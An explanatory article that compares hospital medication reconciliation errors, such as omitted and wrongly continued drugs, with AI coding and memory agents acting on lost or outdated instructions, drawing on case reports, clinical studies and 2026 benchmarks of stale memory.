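# What hospital medication reconciliation failures reveal about outdated instructions in AI agents

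## How medication orders and agent instructions are carried forward

In medication reconciliation, hospital staff compare a patient's drug lists whenever the patient's care is handed over, and resolve any unintended differences. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required it on admission, on transfer and at discharge since 2005 (Salanitro, Kripalani and colleagues, 2013, *Rationale and design of the Multicenter Medication Reconciliation Quality Improvement Study (MARQUIS)*). Hospitals need the routine because a drug order can outlast the situation that called for it, and someone has to notice when it does. A blood thinner stopped for an operation usually has to be restarted afterwards, and a drug needed only for a week in intensive care should stop after that week.

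AI agents have begun to have a similar problem with their instructions. An agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools to run commands, edit files and send messages, and it may return to the same project for months. People give it instructions meant to last, which then pass through summaries, notes and other agents, much as drug orders pass through wards and pharmacies. Some instructions get lost along the way, while others stay in effect long after anyone wants them. Hospitals have spent two decades finding out which remedies help, and some of what they learned may apply to software.

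### The life of a medication order

A medication order is a clinician's instruction for other people to give, change or stop a drug. It has to exist in several places because the pharmacist needs a copy to prepare the drug from, and the nurse needs one to follow and sign when giving it. FHIR, a health data format from the standards organisation HL7, has separate types of record for the order, the supply a pharmacy hands out, the dose the patient received, and anyone's report that the patient takes the drug. Any of these records can be right while the rest are wrong. FHIR also has a format for a curated list of current medications, but HL7 leaves it to each system how to keep that list up to date.

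An order also has a status. HL7's *MedicationRequest Status Codes*, drafted for the next version of FHIR, includes codes for orders that are in draft, active, on hold, completed, stopped partway, or cancelled before the first dose. The on-hold status is awkward because, by definition, the order "might or might not be resumed", so someone has to come back and decide.

On admission, staff try to compile a best possible medication history, a list of what the patient actually takes, from at least two sources. Under the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Medication reconciliation standard operating protocols (SOPs)*, the list should include every medication taken before admission. The doctor then decides what happens to each home drug during the stay. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says that if the patient moves to another ward, the doctor should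 review both the current orders and the pre-admission list, because drugs paused at admission may now be due to restart. At discharge, the hospital records the medications again in several documents. The flow chart in *Medication Reconciliation in the Hospital* (Fernandes and Shojania, 2012) ends with prescriptions, a physician's summary and a schedule for the patient.

By this point the family doctor has a list, the local pharmacy has one, the hospital has several, and the patient has a basket of medicine boxes at home. Staff have even more to compare when a patient arrives from another hospital. AHRQ includes the drugs taken at home, the drugs the sending hospital was giving, and the new orders. It recommends a single shared list, "one source of truth", on which staff date, time and sign every change. That is sensible within one hospital, but the list does not reach the local pharmacy.

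*Electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems and safe discharge* (2019), a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), describes the case of Ann Midson, a 75-year-old with incurable cancer who injected a blood thinner, dalteparin, at home. On a Friday afternoon in March 2018, her family doctor's practice issued a repeat prescription for another 30 days, and a few hours later an ambulance took her to hospital. On Sunday morning, a junior doctor discontinued the dalteparin on the hospital's system and prescribed apixaban tablets instead, to spare her the daily injection.

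Nobody had entered her home medicines on that system, so dalteparin did not appear in its section for stopped drugs. The discharge summary listed apixaban but omitted that dalteparin had been stopped. On Monday the local pharmacy dispensed dalteparin from the existing prescription. The pharmacy had no record of the apixaban because the hospital had supplied it.

Mrs Midson took both drugs for two weeks, through four more contacts with clinicians, until a hospice nurse noticed the duplication on a home visit. She died three days later. An examination found no evidence of a bleed at the time of her death, so the case does not establish that the two drugs killed her. But the stop order had no effect at the pharmacy, even though it took full effect in the system where the doctor entered it.

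A discrepancy is a difference between two lists that should agree. Many discrepancies are fine, such as when dalteparin was missing from the drugs Mrs Midson took home from hospital because a doctor had decided to stop it. A discrepancy is unintentional if nobody decided on it, which staff can't tell from the lists alone. In the study Salanitro and colleagues describe, a pharmacist who finds a mismatch in the orders looks for a clinical reason in the medical record and, if necessary, talks to the medical team. Salanitro and colleagues also distinguish history errors, where staff got the list of home drugs wrong, from reconciliation errors, where the list was right but the orders were wrong.

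An omission error is the loss of an instruction that is still in force. A commission error occurs when people or agents keep following an instruction that is no longer in force, as with Monday's dalteparin.

### Where an agent keeps its instructions

"Delete this file" no longer applies once the agent has deleted the file. "Ask before deleting" is a standing instruction because it should govern later actions as well as the next one. A standing instruction becomes stale when the agent still treats it as current after it has expired, been replaced, or been withdrawn.

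A model works from its context, the text it receives before each step. An instruction that is not in the context cannot guide the model, even if someone gave it earlier. Products differ in how they add instructions to the context and keep them there. The main example here is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, because its public documentation is unusually full.

Coding agents read instruction files, which are text files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. Claude Code, for example, starts with an empty context and loads instruction files into it. According to the format's own website, *AGENTS.md*, more than 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, and OpenAI's main code repository had 88 such files at the last count. The format has no required fields, so authors can record who made a rule, when they made it, and when it expires,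 but they don't have to.

The tools also differ on which instructions take precedence. Under the AGENTS.md convention, the file closest to the code takes precedence, and a user's chat message overrides every file. Claude Code joins all the CLAUDE.md files it finds into one text, and Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. By default, Claude Code reads a project's AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md file in the working directory or above it, and a developer's private CLAUDE.local.md counts as one. A developer who adds a private file of preferences can therefore accidentally stop Claude Code from reading the team's AGENTS.md in their own sessions.

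Claude Code does not re-read its main instruction files at every turn. According to Anthropic, if someone corrects a file during a session, the agent keeps using the old copy until the next compaction, until the user opens the file through a menu, or until a new session starts. Similarly, a nurse working from this morning's printout would not see orders changed since it was printed.

The agent also writes notes for itself in a memory store, a database it reads from in later sessions. In Claude Code, the memory store is a folder of text files. The program loads the start of an index at the beginning of each conversation, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and the agent opens the detailed notes when it needs them. The notes include deadlines and project decisions, which can expire. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until the user or Claude edits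 or deletes them, so a note can outlast the conversation that explained it.

Claude Code stamps such notes with the time of writing, which shows their age but not whether they still hold. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe that old memory can override fresh observation "because nothing marks it as expired". They also find that researchers have worked more on storing and retrieving such state than on governing it or giving it up.

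When a long task fills an agent's context, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the working history with a short summary so that the agent can continue. Claude Code does this automatically as it nears the limit. It then re-reads the project's main instruction file from disk, so rules in that file survive intact. An instruction that someone gave only in the chat survives if the summary includes it. Anthropic notes that compaction summarizes rules tied to particular folders or file types along with everything else, and that these rules load again only when the agent next works with a matching file.

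Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends that developers who build their own agents supply their own summarising prompt when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. Someone first has to discover the loss, though. That is harder with OpenAI's version of compaction, because the compacted item is encrypted and developers cannot read it to check whether a particular rule is still there.

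Finally, instructions can pass to another agent. A subagent is an agent started by another agent to do part of a task, and it usually sees only what it is sent. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent starts without the parent's conversation, so Anthropic tells developers to put any decision it needs into the prompt, the only content the parent passes to it. The subagent doesn't receive the parent's memory notes, and some subagents also start without the project's instruction files. The exception is a fork, a subagent that copies the whole conversation so far. Both kinds return only their final message to the parent. This is a handoff, the passing of work and its instructions from one person, session or agent to the next. A discharge summary is also part of a handoff.

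Unlike drug orders, an agent's instructions mostly have no status. An AGENTS.md file, for example, has no standard field that marks a rule as on hold or stopped. The difference is clearest in revocation, the explicit withdrawal of an instruction or permission. Withdrawing a drug order changes its status, at least in the system where the clinician enters the withdrawal, but withdrawing an agent's instruction often only adds a sentence to the context, which still contains the original instruction.

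### One patient and one agent

A hypothetical patient leaves hospital with three errors in the medication list. Doctors paused a blood thinner before a procedure, and nobody restarted it. Intensive care staff started an acid-suppressing drug to protect the patient's stomach during the stay there, and nobody stopped it. The list also has two brands of the same heart drug, because the hospital stocks a different brand from the one the patient takes at home and nobody removed the old entry.

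A coding agent, also invented, works for a small software team and has three corresponding errors. A developer typed "ask before deleting" into the chat, but the program lost the instruction when it compacted the conversation. The agent still follows last month's release freeze, which is over, because the note remains in its memory store. It also has two rules on where to send a report, one in the project's instruction file and an older one in a developer's personal file.

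The omission errors are dropping the blood thinner and the "ask before deleting" rule, and the commission errors include keeping the acid suppressant and the release freeze. The duplicates are also commission errors, since one entry in each pair should have replaced the other, but the medication and agent cases are less alike here. A patient with two boxes may well take both and get a double dose, while an agent with two contradictory rules may follow different ones at different times, which could be harder to spot.

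*Medication not given*, a report by HSIB's successor body, HSSIB, describes a real case of a paused blood thinner. Doctors withheld apixaban from a man of 87 because of nosebleeds. By day 4 the bleeding had stopped, but the drug was still on pause because he was waiting for a procedure to drain fluid from around his lungs. His doctors expected the procedure within a day or two, but it took place on day 10. On day 11 a doctor meant to restart the apixaban that evening but did not, and on day 12 the man had a stroke, from which he died. The electronic system showed staff that the drug was on pause but never prompted them to review it.

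### Three tests for a hospital practice

Whether a hospital practice carries over to agents depends on three questions:

1. Is the cause of the error the same in agents?
2. Does what makes the practice work exist for agents?
3. Has anyone tried it on agents, with a measured result?

The apixaban case shows why the cause of a hospital failure needs checking before its remedy is applied to agents. The failure was partly due to staffing, because the general ward had no routine medical review at weekends and no nurse was free to co-ordinate on most day shifts. Fixing that would not help agents. But the pause in apixaban also had no review date, and the original reason for it no longer applied. An instruction in an agent's memory store can have the same two problems.

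AHRQ's shared medication list works because each change has a date and a name attached. The same is true of an instruction file under version control, the system programmers use to record every edit. An instruction that survives only in a compacted summary may have no date or name attached.

Salanitro and colleagues remark that hospitals found it fairly easy to document compliance with reconciliation rules without showing that patients were any safer. Agent developers are probably prone to the same measurement problem.

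Developers can copy an agent and give it the same task a hundred times with an instruction and a hundred times without it. Hospitals can't repeat a patient's discharge this way. The third question should therefore be easier to answer for agents, although copying an agent along with its conversation also copies every outdated instruction in it.

Software can also enforce a rule. Anthropic describes its instruction files as context that Claude tries to follow, with no guarantee. For anything that must happen, it recommends a hook, a command that the program runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model decides. A hook that blocks deletions until a person approves them would still work if the agent no longer had the instruction "ask before deleting". Hospital ordering software can similarly stop a doctor from proceeding until a step is completed. But an enforced rule can still become outdated.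 A release freeze written as a hook would keep blocking releases after the freeze had ended, and would do so more reliably than a note.

AHRQ holds that nothing electronic can replace a thorough interview with the patient or a carer, because only they know what the patient actually takes. With an agent, there is no patient to interview. Its use of instructions is easier to check in one respect, because Claude Code can log which instruction files it loaded, when and why. Such a log is better evidence than a person's memory of their tablets, but it doesn't show whether anyone still wants the instruction. That requires finding the person who gave it, who may have left the team or may never have known that the agent wrote it down.

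## Which errors happen when patients move, and how often

About half of patients who enter hospital on several regular drugs have at least one unintentional discrepancy in their admission orders. Most of the errors researchers count at admission are omissions, and doctors who rate the errors tend to think around a third could do some harm. But the usual counting method is better at finding omitted drugs than drugs that should have been stopped.

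### On admission

*Unintended Medication Discrepancies at the Time of Hospital Admission* (Cornish, Knowles and colleagues, 2005) reports on 151 patients who took at least four prescription drugs and were on the general medical wards of a Toronto teaching hospital. The researchers waited 48 hours so that ward staff could correct their own mistakes. A pharmacist or a trained student then interviewed each patient or a carer and checked the answers against pill bottles, the local pharmacy's records or a written list. Wherever the result differed from the doctor's orders, the researchers asked the medical team whether the difference was intentional.

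Eighty-one patients (54%) had at least one unintended difference. There were 140 such differences: 65 missing drugs, 35 wrong doses, 24 wrong frequencies and 16 wrong drugs. The check took a median of 24 minutes per patient, including time to resolve the differences it found.

Missing drugs were the most common error, but wrong drugs looked more dangerous. Three hospital doctors judged that 21 of the 65 omissions could cause at least moderate discomfort or deterioration, compared with 11 of the 16 wrong drugs. Four of the eight errors they rated as severe were orders for drugs the patient was not taking. A doctor ordered propafenone, a heart-rhythm drug, for a stroke patient who had stopped it several months earlier. Another patient, who had a bleeding gut, got an order for the blood-pressure drug ramipril because an old volume of the medical record contained incorrect information. These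 are commission errors, or close to it, but the table of results has no such category and lists them as incorrect drugs.

Judging by the totals, two of the three severe omissions involved patients who kept taking their own supply of diclofenac, a painkiller that can cause bleeding, while the hospital treated them for a bleed. Their doctors didn't know. These errors count as omissions because diclofenac was missing from the doctors' record of what the patients took, but the danger was that the patients kept taking it.

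Other admission studies give similar rates. Vira and colleagues studied 60 patients at a community hospital and found an unintended difference in 60% and a clinically important one in 18%, according to Queen's University's *What is the Impact of Medication Reconciliation?* Ordinary practice had caught none of these differences. *Impact of pharmacy-led medication reconciliation on admission to internal medicine service* (Karaoui, Chamoun and colleagues, 2019) reports errors in 46% of 204 patients at two Beirut hospitals. Omissions made up 72% of the 195 errors, but more than a quarter of all errors involved dietary supplements.

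The more recent *Involvement of Pharmacists in the Emergency Department to Correct Errors* (2023) reports a much higher figure, with doctors making at least one mistake in the drug lists of 93% of 735 emergency patients. All of these patients had come in with a harmful drug effect, so the figure is a poor guide to the error rate among patients in general. Still, the doctors' lists omitted 23% of the drugs involved in those harmful effects.

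In MARQUIS, a six-hospital US study, patients averaged 3.35 unintentional medication discrepancies each before the hospitals began to improve their reconciliation. The number is high partly because Salanitro and colleagues, who describe the study, counted errors in both admission and discharge orders. Most of the discrepancies, 2.12 per patient, were history errors, which began with a wrong list of the drugs the patient took at home. The other 1.23 were reconciliation errors, which arose when doctors decided what to do with the list.

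All of these studies look for differences between medication lists. If a patient still takes a drug that someone should have stopped a year ago, and the hospital orders it again, the lists agree and the researchers count no error. This is probably common. According to *Benzodiazepine receptor agonists in hospitalised patients in the Netherlands* (2026), hospital doctors rarely reassessed or adjusted these sedatives in patients who were already using them. The large share of omissions in admission studies is therefore calculated only from errors that comparing lists can catch.

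### On transfer and at discharge

Researchers have studied moves within a hospital less, but the error rates are no better. Karaoui and colleagues cite a study of two Dutch intensive care settings. Before reconciliation began, 45% of patients had at least one medication error on entering intensive care, and 74% had at least one after leaving. Staff stop and start many drugs during an intensive care stay, so there are more changes to carry over when a patient leaves than when one arrives.

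Medication discrepancies also occur in orders written after surgery. *Hospital-based Medication Reconciliation Practices* (Mueller, Sponsler and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 26 controlled studies, whose comparison groups show what happens under ordinary care. In one of these groups, a nurse took the drug history and the surgeon wrote the orders after the operation. Forty per cent of those patients had a discrepancy in their postoperative orders, and 30% had one that could do harm.

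At discharge, the comparison groups of three studies in the same review had discrepancy rates of 56%, 60% and 68%. *Evaluation of a Novel Audit Tool for Medication Reconciliation at Hospital Discharge* reports a rate of 71% among internal medicine patients at a Canadian hospital, but that figure includes potential discrepancies as well as actual ones. Only one small study in the review by Mueller and colleagues allows a direct comparison of admission and discharge. It found 0.5 discrepancies per patient at admission and 3.3 at discharge, but Mueller and colleagues rated its quality as poor, so the size of the difference may be unreliable.

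Errors can also arise after patients leave the hospital with a correct medication list. McAlister, Padwal and colleagues (2016), in *Medication Discrepancies Associated With a Medication Reconciliation Program and Clinical Outcomes*, followed 433 patients discharged from two Edmonton hospitals, each with a carefully prepared discharge plan. When the researchers telephoned 30 days later, 39% of the patients had at least one unintentional departure from the plan.

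### Long-term drugs lost and short-term drugs kept

Two population-wide studies from Ontario examined opposite errors. In *Association of ICU or Hospital Admission With Unintentional Discontinuation of Medications*, Bell, Brener and colleagues (2011) counted patients whose long-term medication was unintentionally stopped. In *Unintentional Continuation of Medications Intended for Acute Illness After Hospital Discharge*, Scales, Fischer and colleagues (2016) counted patients who went home with a drug that hospitals normally use only during an acute illness. Bell and Scales worked on both studies.

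| | Bell and colleagues | Scales and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 396,380 people aged 66 or over who took a long-term drug continuously; about half went into hospital | More than a million hospital patients aged 66 or over, in groups that had not been taking the drug in question |
| What counted as an error | No renewal of the prescription within 90 days of discharge | A new supply within 7 days of discharge, with no documented reason |
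| Main results | Blood thinners: 19.4% after a hospital stay, 22.8% after intensive care, 11.8% of people who stayed out of hospital | Stomach-acid suppressants: 6.1%; antipsychotics: 1.4% |

Bell and colleagues included people who had not been in hospital because patients also stop taking drugs at home. The rate of stopping blood thinners (a group that here includes drugs such as clopidogrel) was about 8 percentage points higher in hospital patients than in the others. For levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, the difference was little more than one point, 12.3% against 11.0%. These differences are not all due to error, since a doctor may stop a blood thinner on purpose after a bleed. Prescription records don't show why a drug was stopped, so Bell and colleagues call the stops "potentially unintentional".

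Intensive care made unintentional discontinuation more likely for four of the five drug groups. Socha (2011), in *Unintentional Discontinuation of Medications for Chronic Diseases*, gives the researchers' explanation: staff there concentrate on the acute illness, patients are handed over more often, and doctors commonly pause long-term drugs during critical illness. Such a pause is good medicine as long as someone later ends it, but nobody did in the apixaban case that HSSIB investigated.

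Scales and colleagues found that a hospital stay of more than a week was the biggest risk factor for staying on a drug too long. It doubled the odds for inhalers and multiplied them by more than 6 for antipsychotics, which hospitals often give for delirium or agitation. Many patients were still taking the drugs a year later, and the extra prescriptions cost over 18 million Canadian dollars.

More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Medication-related problems in critical care survivors*, a 2023 systematic review, covers studies in which 10% to 61% of intensive care patients who received psychiatric drugs were still on them at discharge. Some of those patients may have needed them, but at one US hospital, 54 of 161 patients went home on antipsychotics or anti-anxiety drugs, and none of the 54 had a documented reason. In the Dutch study of sedatives, doctors stopped most of the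 new prescriptions before discharge, yet nearly one in ten patients with no earlier use went home with one. In *Prescribing and deprescribing of atypical antipsychotics*, only 58% of older patients who began an antipsychotic in hospital without a proper indication had come off it within a year.

The Ontario table's percentages for losing a drug and keeping one too long are shares of different groups, so they don't show that the first error is three times as common. The first is a share of people already on a drug, and the second is a share of the far larger group who had not been taking it. An unexplained acid suppressant was sent home with 34,140 patients, while 5,564 hospital patients lost a blood thinner. These counts don't prove that keeping a drug too long is more common, because the studies cover different years and different drugs. Herzig (2016), in *Capsule Commentary on Scales et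 al., Unintentional Continuation of Medications*, makes a similar point about small rates and large numbers.

Both studies include acid suppressants, but Bell and colleagues count stopping one after hospital as a possible error, while Scales and colleagues count starting one. If a hospital told its doctors to restart every home drug at discharge and continue everything the ward had added, fewer patients would lose a long-term drug, but more would go home with a short-term one. The opposite rule, to stop any drug without a documented reason, would stop the leftover acid suppressants, but also long-term drugs whose reason nobody had written down. Neither team tested such a rule. The conflict follows from what they counted, because in both studies the correct action depends on why the patient has the drug, and a rule that ignores the reason can only reduce one error by increasing the other.

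Some Canadian hospitals print the pharmacy's dispensing history on the admission form so that doctors don't overlook a drug the patient takes at home. But the history also includes drugs the patient has stopped taking, and a doctor in a hurry can reorder those by ticking a box. The invented coding agent from the previous section would have the same problem if it carried every instruction forward. It would keep the rule "ask before deleting", but also the release freeze that ended last month.

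A hospital that tracks only one of the two errors can therefore appear to improve more than it has. *Unintentional Discontinuation of Chronic Medications for Seniors in Nursing Homes* follows 113,088 Ontario nursing home residents who went into hospital and came back. In 2003–2004, 24% of those on thyroid hormone were no longer receiving it a week after discharge. By 2011–2012, that rate had fallen to 4%. For acid suppressants, it fell from 24% to 8%. The change for thyroid hormone is clearly an improvement, since most people who need it need it for life. The change for acid suppressants is less clear, because the study counts every continued prescription as a success, including any that a doctor should have stopped.

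### Errors that ordering software added

By 2005 many people expected computers to solve the problem. Earlier studies had reported that ordering software, which lets doctors type orders instead of writing them on paper, cut medication errors by 17% to 81%. In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) examined whether such software also caused errors. They interviewed and shadowed staff at a 750-bed US teaching hospital and surveyed 261 junior doctors. They identified 22 ways the system made mistakes more likely.

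Several of these errors involve old orders that stayed active. Writing a new order and cancelling the old one were usually separate steps, so a doctor who changed a drug from every eight hours to every six and forgot to cancel the old order left the patient on both schedules. Doctors could need up to 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs, which made the old order easy to miss. Fifty-one per cent of the doctors said that in the past three months the scattered display had delayed them by several hours in cancelling a drug, and 22 per cent said this happened at least a few times a week. Some tests and procedures also came with their own drug orders. If someone called off the test or procedure, those orders stayed active until someone remembered to cancel them.

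Other orders lapsed without anyone noticing. The hospital generally approved antibiotics for three days at a time, to prevent overuse. On the second day, staff put a reminder sticker on the patient's paper chart. But the doctors now worked mainly from the electronic chart, which had no reminder, and the antibiotic ran out. Eighty-three per cent of the doctors had seen this happen in the past three months. Some gaps went on indefinitely because the staff who found them couldn't tell whether a colleague had stopped the drug on purpose.

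Surgery also produced lapses. When a patient had an operation, the system cancelled all of their earlier drugs. The surgeon then entered new orders, which the system held until a recovery nurse activated them. After that, a doctor had to reactivate each drug. Surgical trainees said they sometimes overlooked this last step.

The same software therefore caused both omission and commission errors, depending on what it did when nobody acted. Ordinary orders continued by default, so forgetting one caused a commission error. Antibiotic orders ended by default, as did all orders at surgery, so forgetting one of those caused an omission. Each default has a sensible purpose. For example, letting every drug continue without review after an operation would be risky. But the hospital had put the antibiotic reminder where doctors had stopped looking.

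Critics of the study quickly objected that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the researchers had studied it at only one hospital, which no longer used it (American Medical News, 2005). AHRQ, which had funded the research, also cautioned that one hospital and one product might not represent the industry. Koppel and colleagues concede that studying a single site is a limitation, though they note that the product had held up to 60% of the market. They also acknowledge that the survey measures doctors' memories of risky situations, not injuries to patients, and that without a comparison they cannot say whether paper was worse.

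The percentages probably don't apply to modern software, but the separation between ordering and cancelling is less likely to be limited to old products. In a 2018 case, Mrs Midson's dalteparin was cancelled on one system but still dispensed from another.

### How many of the errors could do harm

Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2013) reviewed 18 studies in *Medication reconciliation during transitions of care as a patient safety strategy* and concluded that most unintentional discrepancies had no clinical significance. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British body that appraises such reviews, reports that clinicians judged a median of 34% of discrepancies significant, with the middle half of the results between 28% and 49%.

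Some estimates fall outside that range. In the MARQUIS hospitals, potentially harmful discrepancies averaged 0.45 per patient, or about 13% of all discrepancies. In a study of 204 inpatients, cited in the paper on the discharge audit tool, reviewers thought 59% of discrepancies would probably have caused harm. They were judging the harm if the error continued after the patient went home, and missing a drug for six months looks much worse than missing it for three days.

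Part of the spread comes from what researchers include. A study that counts every forgotten vitamin will find many errors and a low share of harmful ones, so the number of harmful errors per patient may be a better figure to compare than the percentage. That number works out at 0.36 for both Cornish and colleagues and Karaoui and colleagues. The match is partly luck, because the patients and the rating scales differed so much. But the MARQUIS figure, 0.45 for admission and discharge together, is fairly close, although its total count of errors per patient is more than three times as high.

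The severity ratings are also uncertain. The three doctors in Toronto first scored each error separately, and their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They then easily reached a consensus through discussion, but three other doctors might have settled on different ratings. When the Beirut investigators disagreed, they chose the milder rating. They put only 1% of errors in their "serious" category, while Cornish and colleagues rated 6% as potentially severe. The two scales define their top grades differently, so it is unclear how much of that gap reflects a real difference in severity.

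Differences in method can't explain all of the variation, because the six MARQUIS hospitals followed the same protocol and their rates of potentially harmful discrepancies still ranged from 0.13 to 0.82 per patient. Some of that sixfold range may come from the pharmacists who took the histories or from how ill the patients were. Some of it probably comes from how well the hospitals handled drug lists, in which case a national average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

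Potential harm is also much more common than actual injury. In one trial that Mueller and colleagues reviewed, 11% of patients under ordinary care had a preventable drug injury within 30 days of discharge. In Ontario, patients who had stopped a blood thinner had 10% higher odds of death, an emergency visit or an urgent admission over the following year, and those who had stopped a statin had 7% higher odds. McAlister and colleagues judged 91% of the discrepancies in Edmonton inconsequential and found no link between discrepancies and readmission or death, but their study of 433 patients was probably too small to detect effects like those in Ontario.

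## How AI agents come to act on outdated instructions

An agent can act on outdated information even after it has received newer information. Experiments from 2026 point to three causes. The agent may fail to apply an update it has, or its own notes may not keep the current value. It may also receive an old rule as an instruction but the evidence against that rule as information, which the model gives lower priority. In a simpler case, a file changes after the agent has read it.

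Most of these experiments test facts, such as where a user lives. Only the work on instruction files tests commands.

### Updates that the agent has but doesn't apply

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work, and months later mentions a broken leg. They never say that they have stopped cycling, but an assistant that keeps planning bike commutes has missed the implication. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 such scenarios. In each, a later statement implicitly invalidates an earlier one, and both are buried in a conversation of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

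Every scenario comes with three questions, 1,200 in all. One is a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. Another takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The last is an ordinary request that mentions neither the bike nor the leg, such as one for a commute plan for the week.

The scenarios also differ in how the old statement becomes outdated. In direct invalidation, both statements concern the same thing, as when a user who lived in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In knock-on invalidation, a change in one thing makes a statement about another outdated, as the broken leg does with the cycling. The release freeze in the invented coding agent's notes could end either way. A developer might write that the team is merging changes again, which is direct. Or the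 developer might mention that the new version went out to customers yesterday, and a reader would have to remember what the freeze was for to infer that it had ended.

The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of the answers right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 15.7%.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, knock-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
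| Question assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |

Both models had the whole history in their context, so missing information can't explain the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually say that a fact was out of date when asked directly, but it mostly went along with questions worded as if the fact were still true. This is worrying for agents because people ask them to do tasks, often in requests that contain the outdated assumption, and rarely ask whether an instruction still applies.

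Adding a separate memory system didn't help much. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing systems they tested, running on the older model GPT-4o-mini. When a new statement arrived, LightMem found the old one among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in memory. For ordinary requests, LightMem retrieved the new statement 67.8% of the time, and the answer was still wrong in 78.6% of those cases.

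An outdated statement seems to cause errors just by being present alongside the current one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the newer Qwen3-14B. Every wrong answer was the obsolete one.

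Part of this effect may come from the test material. The "current" facts were invented, and the obsolete ones often matched the real world, so a model that named Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* may have been answering from its training. Still, *StaleBench* (2026) reports a similar effect in a comparison of two ways of managing an agent's memory, in which the model saw no dates. For each of the 468 questions, both methods ranked the same statement first, but accuracy differed by 65.6 percentage points depending on what filled the rest of the context.

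Checking the agent's answer afterwards is hard because an answer can depend on an old fact without stating it, as when an agent suggests weekend activities in Seattle to a user who has moved away. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) had models pick out the outdated assumptions in draft answers. On open-ended requests, even GPT-5.5 found only 38% of them. Sun and He therefore start from a list of what has changed and check the draft against each item.

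The STALE scores warrant some caution. In one of STALE's examples of a knock-on conflict, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The assistant is meant to conclude that the user has moved, though a careful assistant might wonder whether they were on holiday. Experts reviewed all the scenarios, but if many are like this one, some of the failures reflect reasonable doubt.

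The two models in the table also date from February and March 2026. Later scores on the same scenarios are mostly higher, but they come from different set-ups. In August, Sun and He reached 73.6% by having Claude Sonnet 5 write the answers and a series of further model calls audit them. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recasts the knock-on scenarios as an agent that leaves a team and rejoins after its four teammates have changed the plan. Without the paper's proposed checking layer, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 22.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model than Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 46% on knock-on questions in the original test, so the recast version is probably easier for some models. Neither result shows how well a current model does alone.

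Chao and colleagues' own remedy, a prototype that rules on old memories whenever a new statement arrives, raised GPT-4o-mini from 8.7% to 68.0%.

### Notes that lose the current value

An agent that works for months can't keep its whole history in context, so it relies on notes. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) measured how much worse a model answers when it relies on notes, using 78 questions about facts that change partway through a set of conversations. In one condition, the model had all the relevant conversations in its context. In the other, it read them one at a time, rewrote a notes field of at most 300 characters after each, and answered from the notes alone.

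GPT-5.4 scored 92% with the full history and 77% with the notes. It got thirteen questions right with the full history but wrong with the notes, and one the other way around, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Scores dropped more for two older models. GPT-4.1 fell from 91% to 64%, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini fell from 82% to 63%.

The 300-character limit allows only about fifty words, far less than real agents have, so Patel tested whether a higher limit would help GPT-4.1 mini. Under the 300-character limit, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about 2 sessions to about 48. When Patel raised the limit to about 7,150 characters, accuracy stayed at 28%, because the extra room corrected four answers but made four others wrong.

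This second test used only 25 questions, so 28% means seven right answers, and the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from longer notes. It also used a weak model. The result therefore gives only weak reason to doubt that more storage will solve the problem.

Patel attributes the errors both to facts the agent dropped from its notes and to old values it failed to overwrite. Both of Patel's examples are of dropped facts. In one, GPT-5.4 was asked where a friend called Rachel had moved and replied that it had no information about her. This is an omission error. The scores don't show how many of the wrong answers were commission errors, where the agent gave the old value.

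How people word an update probably matters. Patel first tested models on artificial conversations in which each change followed a fixed formula, roughly "X is now Y". With the history in context, the leading models scored 100%. They made mistakes only on real conversations, where people mention changes in passing. Training may also help. In a single training run on artificial examples, a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved from 7 right answers out of 78 to 13.

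It is unclear how well these results apply to commands. Patel's agents were asked a question that pointed them to the fact they needed, whereas an agent about to delete something has to remember without prompting that it was told to check first. On the other hand, an agent may take more care to write down a command than a fact like the number of Korean restaurants a user has tried, which Patel also asked about.

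OpenAI describes a related problem in *Dreaming*, its 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT. The company acknowledges that ChatGPT's original saved memories "tend to go stale over time". In its example, a user asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, flies home, and later gets a list of takeaway restaurants in Singapore. The new system revises memories in the background, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" once the trip is over.

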